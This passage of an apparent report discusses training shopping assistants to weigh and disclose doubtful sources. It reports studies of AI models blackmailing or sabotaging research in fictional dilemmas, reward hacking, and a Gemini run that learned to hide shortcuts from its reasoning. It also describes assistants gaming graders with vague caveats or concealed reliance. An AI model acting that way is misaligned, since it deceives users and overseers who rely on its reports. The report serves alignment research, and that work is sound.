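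The fourth and fifth steps reward an assistant that tells the user about conflicting sources, but the scale gives no credit for admitting that the evidence has a single origin. If all four lists are copies, an answer that presents them as four opinions fails at the third step and gets a 3. An answer that cites all four and calls them copies also gets a 3. One that honestly cites just one of them fails at the second step and gets a 2.

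None of these benchmarks measures both whether an assistant warns users when its advice rests on doubtful sources and whether it stays quiet otherwise. *SafeSearch* could be extended to do this, because it already compares answers with and without a planted page. A tester could use those pairs to see whether the page affected the answer, and then check whether the assistant told the user.

### Training on examples that judge sources

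Developers can start by training a model on examples of the behaviour they want, a method called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* calls this stage "a high leverage place" to influence the safety of Google's Gemini models.

For *NOVA*, Liu and colleagues created about 2,000 examples that teach a model to judge its sources before it answers. They proceeded as follows:

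1. They combined each question with three passages. Some sets contained a correct passage and a contradictory one, some a correct passage and useless ones, and some only useless ones.
2. The model judged every passage and then the set as a whole.
3. It gave an answer and stated its confidence.
4. The researchers filtered the results and trained the model on the good ones.

The model wrote its own examples, so the method did not need a stronger model as a teacher. Training reduced calibration error by 10.9% on questions like those in the training set and by 8.0% on other questions. The gains are modest, but the improvement on other questions suggests that the models learned something more general than the answers to one set of questions.

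A version for product advice would need different judgements. *NOVA* teaches models to fall back on memory when passages conflict, which would make an assistant disregard a good laboratory test. An example based on the vacuum case could instead contain these steps:

- The four similar lists share sentences and give no measurements, so they count as one weak source.
- The laboratory report gives measurements and describes its method.
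- Model B is the better choice, with moderate confidence.
- The advice doesn't depend on the lists, so the answer doesn't mention them.

The training set also needs a version of the same question without the laboratory report, in which the assistant recommends model A tentatively and gives the warning. Without such pairs, a model might learn that copied lists always call for a warning, or never do. The set should also include similar numbers of honest machine-generated pages and dishonest human-written ones, so that style doesn't help the model predict the right response.

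### Rewards for calibrated confidence

After learning from examples, the model can practise on new questions and receive a reward for each answer. This is reinforcement learning. A simple reward for calibration uses the same squared difference as the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (c − y)²

Here c is the stated confidence, and y is 1 if the recommendation was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose model B really has a 70% chance of being better. The assistant scores an average of 0.79 if it says 70%, 0.73 if it says 95% and 0.75 if it says 50%, so it does best by stating its true confidence.

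However, this reward doesn't encourage good recommendations. Recommending model A with 30% confidence would also earn 0.79, because the assistant would be equally honest about a worse choice. So the developer has to add a separate reward for choosing the right product.

Both rewards require someone to know which vacuum is better, and laboratory rankings cover few products. Liu and colleagues point out that earlier work using reinforcement learning to train models' stated confidence dealt mainly with models answering from memory, so it did not have to account for unreliable pages.

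### Principles with reasons

Examples show a model what to do in particular cases, but sellers will keep inventing new cases. A model that has learned to distrust lists with shared sentences may fail to recognise planted forum threads. It might do better if it had learned why shared sentences matter.

Some evidence for this comes from research on much more serious misconduct. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained Claude Sonnet 4, an older Anthropic model, to behave well in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone or sabotage research. Before this training, the model misbehaved in 22% of cases. Training on about 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced this only to 15%. When the examples also explained the model's reasons for acting well, the rate fell to about 3%.

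In an even more efficient set of examples, a user rather than the model faced an ethical dilemma, and the model gave thoughtful advice. About 3 million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of examples that closely resembled the test. The quality of the explanations was crucial. When the researchers left out a final step, in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit its written principles more closely, misbehaviour was 19 times as common.

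They also trained a model on documents about those principles and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. This lowered the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. One risk is that a model learns to recite its principles without following them.

For product advice, a principle might read: "Tell users about doubtful sources when your recommendation depends on them, because they would otherwise think that several people had judged the product." The examples could then apply it outside shopping, such as by having the model explain to a student why five articles based on one press release are not five independent sources. It is unknown whether this would work as well for product advice as for preventing blackmail, because blackmail is plainly wrong, while the right amount of disclosure depends on the price, the evidence and the user's patience.

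Kutasov and colleagues also found that training on situations close to the test can hide a problem. After such training, Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved more often than a later model in situations unlike the training examples. A developer should therefore keep some products and some kinds of planted page out of training and use them for testing. If an assistant was trained on vacuum lists, its score on baby cots and fake forum threads is more informative than its score on more vacuum lists.

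### Rewards for honest reports

An assistant can learn to describe its sources accurately if someone checks the description. After each answer, it could write a separate report of the sources that changed its recommendation or its confidence. The developer would remove those sources, and some that the report left out, to see whether the recommendation or confidence changes. The developer would reward the assistant when its report matched the result.

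The reward for accurately reporting sources should not depend on which sources the assistant used. If a report lost points for admitting reliance on copied lists, the assistant would score higher by denying it. The developer can discourage the reliance itself by rewarding better recommendations.

Removing sources and repeating each question dozens of times would take a lot of compute during training. It would take less compute to do this for a sample of questions and train a small model to predict the result. Zhao and colleagues' work suggests that small models can make related judgements. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 17,477 examples, and it gave exactly the right score for 83.9% of the answers in their benchmark.

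They then used this small model as the only reward for an assistant's answers. The question and the documents stayed fixed, so the assistant could improve only by using the evidence better. On 512 questions, the average score an independent model gave the answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on the seven-point scale, and the share scoring 5 or more rose from 19.1% to 40.2%.

This is the closest evidence that training can improve how honestly assistants use their sources, but the reward has a flaw that matters for shopping. It converts a score of 2 into 0.17 and a score of 3 into 0.33, so when every list is a copy, an assistant gets a higher reward for citing several of them than for citing one. Zhao and colleagues anticipated a related kind of cheating. If all the documents have one origin, no truthful answer can score above 3, so a higher score means the grader made a mistake or the assistant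 learned to present copies as confirmation. The same check would be useful for any reward based on disclosure.

### Caveats on every answer

If an assistant earns a reward for each justified warning and loses nothing for the others, it will learn to warn every time. The developer needs a penalty for unnecessary warnings, and its size determines how suspicious the assistant must be before it speaks. With a reward of 1 for a warning that is due and a penalty of f for one that isn't, a warning pays when the chance that it is due exceeds

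f ÷ (1 + f).

The earlier cost-benefit comparison gave thresholds of 37.5% for the vacuum cleaner and about 94% for the charging cable, which correspond to penalties of 0.6 and 15. A single penalty for all products would therefore produce too many warnings about cables or too few about vacuum cleaners and cots.

The grader must also recognise vague caveats. Otherwise, an assistant could add "some sources may be less reliable" to every answer. It would be rewarded when a warning was due and avoid the penalty for unnecessary warnings, because the sentence hardly sounds like one.

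### Raters who prefer confident answers

Many developers also train models on people's ratings of their answers, or on scores from a model that imitates those ratings. A user who wants to buy a vacuum may well prefer "get model B" to a careful account of the evidence. OpenAI has reduced caveats in one of its models in response to user feedback.

Even a slight preference for confidence can undo a good calibration reward. Suppose raters add a bonus of k × c to the reward, where c is again the stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p, the assistant now earns most by stating

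c = p + k ÷ 2.

With a bonus of 0.2 × c, where c is the assistant's stated confidence, an assistant that is right 70% of the time would learn to say it is 80% confident. Raters would not notice the overconfidence, because they rarely find out which vacuum was better.

When Kutasov and colleagues used a model of people's preferences to select training examples, the results were even worse than the 15% they got from selecting for good behaviour alone. They think the model poorly captured how an assistant should behave in those situations. Raters of product advice would probably do better if they could see the sources and the laboratory ranking before judging an answer, though this would make each rating slower and more expensive.

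### Penalties that hide the reliance

A developer might penalise answers that mention copied lists, to stop an assistant from relying on them. The assistant could then keep relying on the lists and avoid the penalty by not mentioning them.

Google observed something similar while developing its Gemini 4 models. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that penalised the model for taking shortcuts, meaning ways to earn the reward without doing the task properly. The penalty accidentally applied to the model's reasoning, the text it produces while working towards an answer. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

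Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. Someone who counted only the words would have thought the training was a success. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start would have become 126 by the end. The number that the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46.

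In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty is the likely cause. The run was small and produced none of Google's released models, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Written reasoning also differs from an answer to a user. But the incentive would be the same for product advice if raters marked down every answer that admitted to weak sources.

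Google gives the result as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning. An assistant's developer could follow the same policy and keep the reasoning as evidence of which pages the assistant doubted. The developer still has to train the answer, because users read it and its warnings have to be useful. Any penalty for unnecessary warnings should depend on whether the advice rested on the doubtful sources. To find out, the grader has to remove those sources and see whether the advice changes, rather than rely on the answer's wording.

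The developer should repeat the removal test after training, preferably on the consumer version, which can show different sources from the developer interface. Suppose that removing the copied lists changed the advice in 40% of cases before training and 38% after, and that the assistant mentioned the lists in 30% of those cases before training and 5% after. Fewer users will complain about caveats, but the assistant still relies on the lists almost as often and discloses this much less often.
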